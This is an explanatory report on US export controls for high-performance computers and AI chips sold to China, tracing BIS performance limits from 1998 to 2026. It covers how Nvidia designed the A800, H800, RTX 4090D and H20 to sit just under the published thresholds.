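Computer makers complained that the limits rose too slowly for products that changed every few months. They argued that restricting machines others could sell only sent customers to foreign competitors. The waiting period for raising the notice threshold added to the delay, and Congress cut it to 60 days in October 2000. But American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competition in tier 3, according to a second 1998 summary of GAO's *Export Controls*. That finding predates most of the increases, so it does not settle whether later limits would have cost them sales.

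Critics in Congress thought the Clinton administration was loosening the limits too readily. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were linking slower American machines into clusters, and that China's resistance to inspections kept officials from checking how they were used. It recommended lowering the permitted speeds if China kept refusing to cooperate. The administration agreed that it needed to be able to visit the machines, but thought it wasteful to inspect every one regardless of the buyer.

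The notices ended without a repeal. The notice level rose each time the President raised the licence limit, and on 20 March 2001 both stood at 85,000 MTOPS. No machines fell between the two levels any longer, and BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* stated that exporters no longer had to file notices. The duty to inspect machines after delivery also covered fewer machines, because Congress had tied it to the notice level in 1999. In the year to September 2001, the bureau approved only 32 computer licences, 22 of them for tier 3, and denied one.

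In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful measure to base them on, but the 1998 act prevented this. The House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 against repealing the act's computer provisions. In June 2017, sixteen years after the last notices were due, President Trump delegated the task of reporting to Congress on changes to the notice level to the Secretary of Commerce.

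## The October 2022 limit and the chips Nvidia built to fit under it

On 7 October 2022, more than twenty years after the computer notices lapsed, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the country's first performance limit for AI chips, which applied to sales to China. Sellers needed a licence to ship a chip above the limit, and BIS would normally refuse the application. There was no notification range, so they could ship a chip below the limit without telling anyone.

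In late August 2022, before the October limit, Nvidia and its competitor AMD said the Commerce Department had put controls on their advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 data-centre chip, according to Euronews (2022). The controls put at risk the $400 million in quarterly sales that Nvidia had expected from China, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Two conditions, both required

BIS restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing speed of at least 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A year later, BIS renamed this measure TPP and defined it more exactly. The second was a rate of data exchange with other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and every connection except those to the chip's working memory.

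The White House targeted chips with fast links because they were especially suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers, according to Fortune. Gaming cards can calculate quickly but usually have slow links to other cards, so the second condition also exempted most consumer products from the controls.

BIS appears to have set both limits based on the A100. Nvidia's datasheet lists the chip at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying the two gives 4,992, about 4 per cent above the limit. The A100's NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between processors, carries 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

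Sellers found it unclear how to calculate whether a chip exceeded the limits. One told BIS that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and another asked how to add up the transfer rate. BIS agreed a year later that the speed calculation was ambiguous. The ambiguity made little difference to Nvidia's newer H100, which was at more than three times the limit by any reasonable calculation.

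### The same speed with slower links

Nvidia needed to get below only one of the two limits, and it chose to reduce the transfer rate. In China, the A800 replaced the A100 and the H800 replaced the H100. The table gives the versions that companies install in large servers, and its processing figure uses the dense speed, as the rule required. PCIe is the standard connection between a chip and the rest of its server.

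| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Processing figure (limit 4,800) | NVLink (GB per second) | NVLink plus PCIe (limit 600) | Licence needed for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 664 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 464 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 1,028 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 528 | No |

Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for buyers of Lenovo servers, gives the A800's speed. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version of the A800 also gives 400 gigabytes per second for NVLink. The H100 figures are from Nvidia's datasheet, with the advertised 16-bit speed halved to give the dense figure.

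Figures for the server version of the H800 are less certain. The personal technical blog zrss reports finding no official specification and takes its figures from resellers and online videos. But the H800 plug-in card follows the same pattern. *TESLA H800*, from the board maker AFOX, lists the same 16-bit speed that Nvidia gives for the H100 card, with NVLink at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

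The rule counted all of a chip's connections, including PCIe, which helps explain why Nvidia went as low as 400 GB/s on NVLink. A chip with NVLink just under 600 GB/s would have gone over the limit once PCIe was included. At 400 GB/s, both chips stayed under the limit even with PCIe counted.

BIS had also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so Nvidia could not sell a full-speed chip slowed by a setting that customers could reverse. A company spokesperson told Reuters, in a statement carried by Euronews, that the A800 passed the government's "clear test" and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the chip.

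The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. Even on Nvidia's fiscal calendar, that quarter ended about three weeks after BIS released the limit, so Nvidia must have started work on the chip before the release, probably after the August restrictions showed what officials were measuring.

Both chips fell into a lower entry on the control list, which required a licence for exports to only a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Exporters still needed a licence if they knew the chips were for a Chinese supercomputer, because BIS had added a separate control on that use.

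Nvidia also removed nearly all of the H800's 64-bit speed, which matters for physical simulations such as weapons modelling but hardly at all for AI. The distributor Integral System lists 24 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H100 card and 0.8 trillion for the H800 card. This cut did not help the chip get under the new limit, because the rule used whichever bit length gave the highest result. Nvidia may have made the cut because older controls on whole computers are based on their 64-bit speed.

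### What the slower links cost in training

The cost depends on how much of a training run the chips spend waiting for data from each other. NVLink on the H800 runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900, so a transfer takes 2.25 times as long. If *w* is the share of the time that H100s would spend waiting for NVLink, the same run on H800s takes

1 + 1.25 × *w*

times as long. At a tenth of the time waiting, the run takes 12.5 per cent longer, and at a fifth, 25 per cent. The A800's cut was smaller, from 600 to 400, so the corresponding figures are 5 and 10 per cent.

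Industry experts gave Reuters a similar range in May 2023. They expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 per cent longer on some AI tasks, though they said it could double some costs. In the formula above, that range corresponds to H100s waiting for NVLink 8 to 24 per cent of the time.

The loss is lower partly because Nvidia's cut affected NVLink, which connects the chips inside a server, but not the separate and much slower network that usually carries data between servers. Developers can also have chips calculate while data is moving, so a slower link causes no delay if the calculation takes longer than the transfer.

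### How Chinese developers used them

Large Chinese companies bought the chips readily. Tencent, which runs WeChat, estimated in April 2023 that H800 systems would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, according to the same Reuters report. Tencent was comparing the H800 with its older equipment, and the new chip was a large improvement even with slower links. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

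The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that published a technical report on its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran throughout. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with many specialised parts of which it uses only a few for each token. It has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. The parts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. DeepSeek reported that, without countermeasures, traffic between servers would have taken about as long as the calculation.

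Its engineers therefore scheduled the work so that calculation and transfers overlapped, and limited each token to four servers at most. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 per cent, to manage the traffic. Most of the difficulty came from the network between servers and would also have affected a developer with H100s, so the export limit does not explain all of that 15 per cent.

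The Reuters range gives a rough estimate of the limit's effect on DeepSeek. If the H800 made the run 10 to 30 per cent longer, H100s would have finished it 5 to 13 days sooner and saved between $0.5 million and $1.3 million at the same hourly rent. The real effect may well have been smaller, since the engineers had designed the software around the H800 and H100s might have cost more to rent. A company could tolerate a delay of that size, and it did not stop DeepSeek from training a large model.

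DeepSeek published these results more than a year after BIS tightened the limit and ended new H800 sales to China. Chips that had already arrived stayed in use.

### Why BIS changed the test

BIS revised the limit in October 2023. It wrote that it had learned that some chips outside the controls could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted. It based the revision on public reporting, public comments and intelligence. BIS did not name the chips or give measurements in that finding, but the H800 fits the description, and a loss of 10 to 30 per cent is consistent with "nearly comparable".

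The revised test has no transfer-rate condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the removal to public comments, recent technological developments, which it does not specify, and the agency's analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, however, the agency told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, although the new definition does not include it.

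The processing figure stayed at 4,800. Without the transfer-rate condition, this was enough to restrict both the A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at 15,824. The 2022 limit had failed because of the way BIS combined its two figures. When a chip is restricted only if it meets both conditions, its maker can design it to miss whichever is easier, and each further condition adds another way to avoid the restriction.

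BIS then added a second test based on performance density. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a maker divides a chip with a TPP of 16,000 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 4,000, which is below the main limit, but its density is the same as the original chip's because performance and area have both been divided by four. The smaller chips therefore still need a licence if the original chip's density was at least 5.92.

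When BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test, it lost a measurable difference between data-centre chips and gaming cards. The processing figure alone would have covered some consumer products, so BIS introduced an exemption for consumer chips and a notice requirement for a small number of high-end gaming ones. A chip's treatment now depends partly on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres, which a seller cannot calculate from a datasheet. The new test also lets makers give a chip the fastest links they can build, as long as its TPP and density stay low enough. BIS dealt with chips just below the new limits through the notification range.

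### A bad limit, or the nature of limits

On one reading, BIS picked a poor test. Nvidia kept the H100's full computing speed and reduced the rate at which chips exchange data, a loss that developers could partly work around. BIS had also acted in a hurry. It consulted its technical advisory committees but thought the security concerns too urgent to publish a draft for comment first. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that it had known the rule might have unintended effects, and said it had worked extensively with the committees since issuing it to revise the figures. On this view, the agency repaired the limit once it had better advice.

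The other reading is that companies will build a chip to fit under any published figure. *'We cannot let China get these chips'* (Martin, 2023) reports that Nvidia designed three new AI products for China even after the revision. BIS evidently expected such attempts, since it described the density figure as a way to pre-empt future workarounds.

Nvidia's response to the revised rule suggests that a better limit would not have stopped it from redesigning its chips. A better limit would, however, have forced it to cut their performance more. Under the 2022 test, Nvidia did not have to reduce the H100's processing speed. Under a limit on processing speed alone, it would have had to reduce that speed by about 70 per cent. Chinese developers therefore lost little under the measure BIS chose.

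Nvidia said it had followed the published rules, and the figures support this. The chips it sold were below the government's limit, and under the rule companies were to rely on the highest speeds in their own brochures. BIS made a similar point when a commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. It replied that such programmes are designed to follow the rules as written, so they cannot replace regulation.

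Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took a harder line in December 2023. Martin reports that she singled out Nvidia at a defence conference and warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China use it for AI, she would "control it the very next day". Under that approach, officials would move the limit whenever a company designed a capable chip to fit under it.

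## The 2023 notification rule: 25 days for chips just below the limit

When BIS rewrote its chip limit in October 2023, it expected companies to design new chips just under the new figures. It therefore added a band of slower chips to the control list, but let sellers ship them to China after giving the government 25 days' notice. This permission, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), took effect on 17 November 2023. Officials had used much the same procedure for computers in 1998, with ten days' notice and a simpler test of which products needed it.

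### The two tiers

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorted chips by TPP and performance density. The last two columns of the table list what a seller needs to ship them to China.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density | Chips designed or marketed for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (upper) | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence | Notice under NAC |
| 3A090.a (upper) | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence | Nothing under 3A090 |
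| 3A090.b (lower) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notice under NAC | Nothing under 3A090 |
| 3A090.b (lower) | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notice under NAC | Nothing under 3A090 |

BIS wrote the last condition as a TPP of 1,600 or more, with no upper limit, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the upper tier anyway. The two lower-tier rows overlap, so the last one adds only chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400.

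A larger area can move a data-centre chip from the upper tier to the lower, or take it off the list entirely. With a TPP of 2,000, a chip of 500 square millimetres has a density of 4 and needs a notice, while a chip of 700 square millimetres has a density of 2.9 and needs neither a notice nor a licence.

BIS described the lower-tier chips as less powerful but still able to train large AI systems if used by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor". A maker can still get a chip below the lower tier if the chip is large enough.

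The machines that print chips cannot expose much more than 850 square millimetres at once. A chip made from a single piece of advanced silicon with a TPP of 2,400 therefore has a density of at least 2.8, far above the floor of 1.6, and needs at least a notice if it is for data centres. For a TPP just under 2,400, the floor rises to 3.2, so a chip larger than 750 square millimetres falls below it. A company that wanted to sell to China without notices could design such a chip, as Nvidia did with the H20.

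### Why one exception covers slower data-centre chips and faster gaming chips

3A090 does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is under 4,800, whatever their density. BIS added this exclusion as a note to the entry to keep the new tiers from covering more and more of these chips over time. Without it, the density test would have restricted many ordinary graphics cards. For example, a gaming chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, which would put it in the upper tier.

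The exclusion stops at 4,800. Gaming cards above that figure calculate as fast as some restricted data-centre chips, and BIS had just dropped the link-speed condition that used to exempt them. Rather than leave these cards under the ordinary licence requirement, BIS made them eligible for NAC. The exception therefore covers data-centre chips below the upper limit and gaming chips above it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to monitor the data-centre chips because buyers with enough of them could train large models. For the gaming chips, BIS said in its October 2023 press release that notices would "increase visibility into shipments" and prevent misuse. In both cases, officials wanted to know who was buying but did not think the chips dangerous enough to refuse exports by default.

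### How a seller files a notice

The seller first has to check that no other licence requirement applies, because NAC does not override most of the rules on particular buyers and uses. It does override one of them, the licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so a seller can notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of a sale to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country. The 2023 version of NAC also had its own ban on sales for military uses or to military users. The later text, in BIS's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, leaves such sales to the general rules.

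The seller needs a written purchase order before each shipment, except for commercial samples, but it does not need orders for the full amount when it files. Since April 2024, the quantity and value in the notice can be estimates of future sales. One notice covers repeated shipments of the same item to the same user until they reach those totals. A company can therefore file well before it has made all the chips, as long as it knows who will use them.

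The seller files the notice through the bureau's online licensing system, using the licence application form with "NAC" entered as the special purpose, and includes the chip's performance figures and datasheet. The seller does not need an official classification first, though BIS said that having one would help because its staff would already know the product.

The filing instructions of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allow one consignee and one end user per notice, and officials return any notice that names more. A distributor cannot be a party. A notice can list up to six items, but BIS recommends listing a single model.

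BIS reviews the notice together with the other export control agencies and has 25 calendar days from registration to respond. If officials want a licence application, they tell the seller within that time. Otherwise, BIS posts an answer in its tracking system on day 25. The seller either receives a confirmation number, which it must enter in its customs filing, or learns that it cannot use the exception.

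That number is a small but useful difference from 1998, when sellers could ship on the eleventh day if nobody had objected. A seller of AI chips must have confirmation before shipping. But the sale still goes ahead by default, because the system issues the confirmation if no agency has objected.

Only three events stop the 25-day clock under the November 2024 text: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, and a system failure lasting several days. BIS cannot stop it to question the seller or check on the buyer abroad, although it can for a licence application.

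After an objection, the type of licence review depends on the chip. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*, BIS adopted case-by-case review in April 2024 for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, which it called "less sensitive". It kept the presumption of denial for upper-tier data-centre chips. An exporter therefore still has a reasonable chance of getting a licence for a gaming card that draws an objection.

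### Why BIS would not list the eligible chips

In questions and answers published after the rule, BIS said that the 25-day review was not a formality and that it could refuse NAC for a chip that met every technical condition, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls*. Officials would consider the type of item, the quantity, the buyer and the use, which are much the same factors that they weigh in a case-by-case licence review.

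Companies had suggested that BIS publish a list of eligible chips to reduce the burden on exporters. BIS declined, saying its decision also depended on buyers, uses and volumes. It expected different exporters to file notices for the same chip, and each approval would apply only to the exporter that had filed the notice.

BIS's reason is partly sound, because a list of chips cannot establish that a particular buyer is safe. But BIS could have used a list to settle the technical questions once for everyone, such as a chip's density or whether its maker designed it for data centres, and left officials to spend the 25 days on the buyer. BIS evidently expected to have much of this information. It told exporters who did not know a chip's density to authorise BIS to ask the chip's designer, and added that in most cases it would probably have the figure already.

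A chip designer can calculate from a drawing that a data-centre chip will fall in the notification range, but not whether BIS will let customers have it. Confirming a sale to one customer does not oblige BIS to confirm the next. A chip just below the range needs no such confirmation. The company loses some sales if officials object to particular buyers, but it may lose all of them at once, possibly after production, if they object to the chip itself.

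In November 2023 Nvidia's finance chief told investors that the company was working on data-centre products that complied with the new rules, including some for which the government did not want advance notice of each shipment.

### Sales that need no notice

The notice requirement applies to exports to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their companies abroad. The 2023 rule also required licences for upper- and lower-tier chips going to other countries that the United States considers a risk for national security or missile technology. NAC originally covered those sales too, but did not require notice for them. In April 2024 BIS moved them into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which covers the same kinds of chip.

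A customs bulletin, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024), told exporters to enter a separate code for ACA exports in the government's export filing system. Officials can therefore count these shipments afterwards, though this procedure gives them no chance to stop the shipments beforehand.

ACA also covers transfers inside China. Suppose a Chinese company receives lower-tier chips after BIS has confirmed a notice, and a year later sells them to another company in China. The resale needs a purchase order and must comply with the rules on particular buyers and uses, but nobody has to tell BIS. There is no customs filing either, because the resale is not an export from the United States.

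This weakens the main benefit of a notice, telling officials who the user is, because they learn only the first user's name. An exporter who knew of a planned resale could hardly name the intermediary as the end user, and the ban on distributors has a similar aim. Neither safeguard helps if the first buyer changes its mind or never disclosed its plans. BIS would then have to find out about the second owner by other means, in a country where it has had difficulty inspecting goods since the 1990s.

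The rules for Chinese companies outside China are less clear. BIS's explanation of the April 2024 changes suggested that ACA would cover transfers to them within a country, but Akin Gump pointed out that the regulation's text did not include that provision. A Chinese subsidiary in Vietnam could not tell from the text whether an exception applied to buying chips already there.

### The RTX 4090 and the 4090D

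Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, is an example of a consumer chip above the limit. Nvidia rates it at 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, without counting skipped zeros, which gives a TPP of about 5,285, or 10 per cent over the 4,800 limit. The card has no NVLink, so it fell far below the transfer-rate condition in the 2022 rule and Nvidia could sell it freely in China. On the day BIS released the 2023 rule, Nvidia told investors that the new requirements covered the card.

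A seller could still use NAC for a gaming card, but the procedure suits such cards badly. Makers usually sell them to distributors and shops, which sell to thousands of individuals. A notice requires a single end user and no distributor, which works for a company ordering cards for its own offices. But a shop does not know its customers' names 25 days before the cards leave the factory, and Nvidia could hardly file a notice for each player.

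At the end of December 2023, about six weeks after the rule took effect, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It had 14,592 of the small processing units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores, against 16,384 in the original. At the same rated clock speed, that reduces the TPP to about 4,707:

5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 4,707

The new card was about 2 per cent below the limit. Nvidia kept the 24 gigabytes of memory and the memory bandwidth. It said that the card ran games about 5 per cent slower than the original and that it had designed the card to comply fully with the export controls.

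Losing those cores brought the RTX 4090D's TPP under 4,800. Below that limit, 3A090 excludes chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, so Nvidia could sell any number to Chinese distributors without a notice. Without the exclusion, the chip would have been in the upper tier. Its silicon measures about 609 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.7, well above the 5.92 that puts a data-centre chip in that tier.

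Buyers lost 11 per cent of the computing speed, which adds a few hours to a two-day job training a small model on one card. The government no longer received any information about the sales under this rule. The fixed limit at the top of the exclusion gave Nvidia a reason to cut the chip's speed slightly, and avoiding the awkward filing procedure was a stronger reason.

The card was not necessarily a serious gap in the controls. It has less than a third of the H100's memory and no fast link to other cards, so it is a poor substitute for training the largest models. But BIS had decided that cards of almost exactly this performance should be reviewed before they went to China, and the rule did not lead to a review of this one.

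### A word problem inside a numerical rule

The exclusion that covers the RTX 4090D depends on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". This phrase matters more than most of the numerical limits that make up the rest of the two tiers. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 and a density of 7.7 needs a licence if it is designed or marketed for datacenters, but otherwise 3A090 places no requirement on it.

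Nvidia uses the same chip design, the AD102, in the RTX 4090 and in the L40S, a card it sells for data-centre servers. The L40S needs a licence for China, while the RTX 4090 qualifies for NAC. It makes more sense to apply "designed" to the finished product, including its cooling, its memory and the machine it fits into, because the two cards would be hard to tell apart by their silicon alone. BIS did not spell this out.

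"Marketed" is easier to check because a maker's brochures are public, but the maker also writes them. Nvidia's software licence for GeForce cards has long barred their use in data centres, which supports its position that it does not market them for that purpose, but customers can ignore the restriction. In November 2023 Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese workshops were removing the gaming coolers from RTX 4090s and refitting the cards for AI servers. This did not change the card's classification, because the rule's wording concerns how the maker designs and markets the product.

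The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also described the dividing line in different ways. The regulation separates chips for data centres from all others, but in its alert to exporters, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, BIS asked for documents on whether a chip was for "datacenter or consumer use". Workstation cards for engineers and film studios fit neither of the alert's categories well. Under the regulation's wording they should count as non-data-centre chips, unless the maker also promotes them for servers, as some do.

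The Bureau of Industry and Security said the key aims of the 2023 rules included reducing complexity and increasing clarity. In 2023 it asked the public how it might define the exclusion more precisely, but Akin Gump noted that its April 2024 corrections to the rules did not explain the phrase further.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase "designed or marketed" loose. In 2022 BIS set a measurable limit on the transfer rate between chips, and Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 by staying below it. A maker cannot avoid the looser wording by lowering one number, because officials can look at the whole product. A company that sold an obvious data-centre chip in a gaming box would be taking a legal risk.

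Above 4,800, the seller must send BIS a datasheet, so officials can check whether a supposed gaming card is really for data centres. Below 4,800, the seller classifies the chip itself and files nothing. BIS will see a mistaken or dishonest classification only if the seller asks for an official ruling or an investigator looks into it. The vague term therefore gets the least official attention in the range where it makes the most difference.

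### What outsiders know about its use

The American computer notices of 1998 left a detailed record because government auditors counted them, but NAC has no comparable record. The 2023 rule, the filing instructions and the alert contain no figures on notices, confirmations or objections, and the records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 cover only licences.

One commenter on the 2022 rule had asked BIS to be as open as possible with any licensing data it published, and to include pending applications, intended refusals, cases returned without a decision and licences with restrictive conditions. This detail matters because, under the computer notices, returned applications had blocked far more sales than formal denials. A count of NAC refusals alone could mislead in the same way, since an exporter that learns it must apply for a licence may give up.

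The best-known case that may have been a NAC refusal involves a chip that AMD designed for China. In March 2024 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that AMD had sought the Commerce Department's clearance to sell the chip and that officials had told the company it needed a licence. AMD had designed the chip to comply with the export rules, and it was slower than the versions AMD sold elsewhere. It was unclear whether AMD would apply for a licence.

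The report would fit if AMD had filed a NAC notice that drew an objection, requested an official classification in which BIS found that the chip belonged in the upper tier, or received an "is informed" letter. Public accounts do not show which of these happened, and they do not give the chip's TPP and density, which would narrow the possibilities.

If AMD filed a notice for a lower-tier chip, BIS was using NAC to stop sales that the published figures appeared to allow, as it had warned in its questions and answers. If the chip was in the upper tier, AMD had misjudged the limit or disagreed with BIS about the calculation, and the case is not evidence of how BIS handles notices. Either way, AMD learned the answer only after spending money on a design for the Chinese market.

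Without counts of notices and their outcomes, nobody outside government can tell how strict the review is. If BIS confirmed nearly every notice, officials might have been lenient, or sellers might have filed only for harmless buyers. If there were hardly any notices, companies may have moved their products out of the range, as Nvidia did with the RTX 4090D. The bottom of the range would then act as a second fixed limit, at 2,400 for most data-centre chips and 4,800 for gaming cards. Nvidia's case suggests this, but it doesn't show how many other companies filed.

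BIS could settle much of this by publishing the number of notices each year, the share that drew objections, how many of those led to licences, and a rough split between gaming and data-centre chips. It could do so without naming buyers or sellers.

### Section 740.8 after the rule of November 2026

NAC and ACA share section 740.8 of the EAR, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised more than once. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for worldwide chip licensing, changed both NAC and ACA. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

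NAC appears to still be in effect, since BIS still had filing instructions for it in August 2026. Holland & Knight names two license exceptions that the November rule removed, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, and neither is NAC or ACA. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including several exceptions. The Diffusion Rule had also changed section 740.8, so an exporter should check the current wording before relying on the 2024 conditions.

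The November rule may also have narrowed NAC. It requires a licence for advanced chips, including lower-tier ones, that a seller knows are for a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (about 3,000 chips with a TPP of 4,000 each). BIS placed this requirement in part 744 of the EAR, and the 2024 text of NAC overrode only one rule in that part, the one on Chinese companies abroad. If NAC is still limited in this way, and the new requirement makes no allowance for it, a large Chinese cloud company can no longer receive lower-tier chips for such a data centre on 25 days' notice. The seller would have to apply for a licence, even if officials thought the chip harmless.

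## The H20: a chip below the notification range, stopped by letter in 2025

Under the 2023 rule, sellers had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 25 days' notice before shipping a lower-tier data-centre chip to China, but they could ship chips below that tier without notice. Nvidia designed three chips to fall below that tier. The most capable, the H20, was its main AI chip for China from early 2024 until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence, although no published limit had changed.

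### Three chips under the lower tier

A data-centre chip enters the lower tier at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if its performance density is 3.2 or more. Wccftech (2023) listed the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a figure that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero. The dense speed, which the rules use, is half of that:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same silicon as the H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is

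2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The table gives the same calculation for Nvidia's other two chips for China, the L20 and L2, using Nvidia's dense 16-bit speeds. TechPowerUp gives the L20's die area. Guru3D expected the L2 to use AD104 silicon, which measures about 294 square millimetres.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Limit it stays just under |
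|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.25 | TPP of 1,600 |

All three chips are within 4 per cent of a limit. The L2 is small and has a high performance density, but 3A090 sets no density limit below a TPP of 1,600. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". They published the chips' specifications on 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect.

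With the A800 and H800, Nvidia had mainly slowed the links between chips. For the H20, it also had to reduce calculation speed, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* pointed out. The H20 calculates about 85 per cent more slowly than the H100. Using the H100's large piece of silicon helped Nvidia keep the H20 under the density limit. With the same TPP and an area of 740 square millimetres or less, the H20 would have needed a notice.

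The L20 also shows how much the words "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" mattered. It uses the same silicon as the RTX 4090D, a gaming card with a TPP of about 4,700 that Nvidia could sell in China without a notice. To sell a data-centre card without a notice, Nvidia had to cut the TPP to 1,912.

### Slow calculation, fast memory

The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100. Wccftech listed the H20 with 96 gigabytes at 4,000 gigabytes per second, while Longport's *Compared to the H100, how does the performance of NVIDIA's AI chips* gives the H100 80 gigabytes at about 3,400 gigabytes per second. Guru3D put the H20's links to other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's and more than twice the A800's. The TPP and density calculations use none of these figures.

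Patel and colleagues estimated that one of the new chips, identified in their title as the H20, was more than 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running large language models. A simple calculation gives a similar result. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, or 70 gigabytes, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 49 tokens a second for a single user and the H20 to about 57.

The H20's slow calculation is noticeable when a user submits a long document. Processing each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A 10,000-token document therefore takes the H100 at least 0.7 seconds and the H20 at least 4.7 seconds.

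Operators usually serve many users in each pass through the weights. The users share the time spent reading the weights from memory, but each still needs their own calculation. On the same assumptions, the H20 writes answers faster than the H100 when each pass serves up to about 40 users, and the H100 is faster beyond that. Reading the stored record of each conversation also takes time, which raises the crossover point. Real systems run below these peak speeds, so the comparison is only approximate.

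A developer training a model would need almost seven H20s to match the calculation speed of one H100. Matching the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 would take about 13,700 H20s, along with more servers and electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's fastest chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's TPP and 5.16 times its TPP per dollar, so by that measure the 2023 limits left Chinese buyers far behind.

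### Raimondo's warning and the sixteen months after it

On 2 December 2023, at about the time Nvidia planned to start mass production of the new chips, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened that if a company redesigned an AI chip around a limit, she would control it "the very next day". The H20 fitted that description well. Nvidia told Fox Business that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" in developing compliant products (*Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*).

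In *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*, an opinion article in The National Interest, the software engineer Dylan Dean argued that the Commerce Department, by setting the limits, had accepted the sale of chips below them, and that it should have set a lower limit if it wanted one. He called the H20 a chip "designed in good faith" and warned that a ban would waste design work and manufacturing.

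Raimondo left office in January 2025 without placing export controls on the H20. The government sent the letter in April, sixteen months after her warning. Nvidia's account of the letter does not explain the timing.

The chip reached Chinese customers later than Nvidia had planned, according to Tom's Hardware, so there were few sales to stop in December 2023. BIS had also just finished rewriting the limits, and controlling the H20 at once would have meant admitting that the new lower tier started too high. Officials had drawn that tier mainly with training in mind, and the H20 looked weak by its measures. Staffing may also have played a part. Martin reports that in the same speech Raimondo asked Congress for more money for the bureau, whose budget was $200 million.

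BIS began restricting fast memory chips in December 2024, but only those sold separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the new entry left out memory packaged with a processor, as in the H20.

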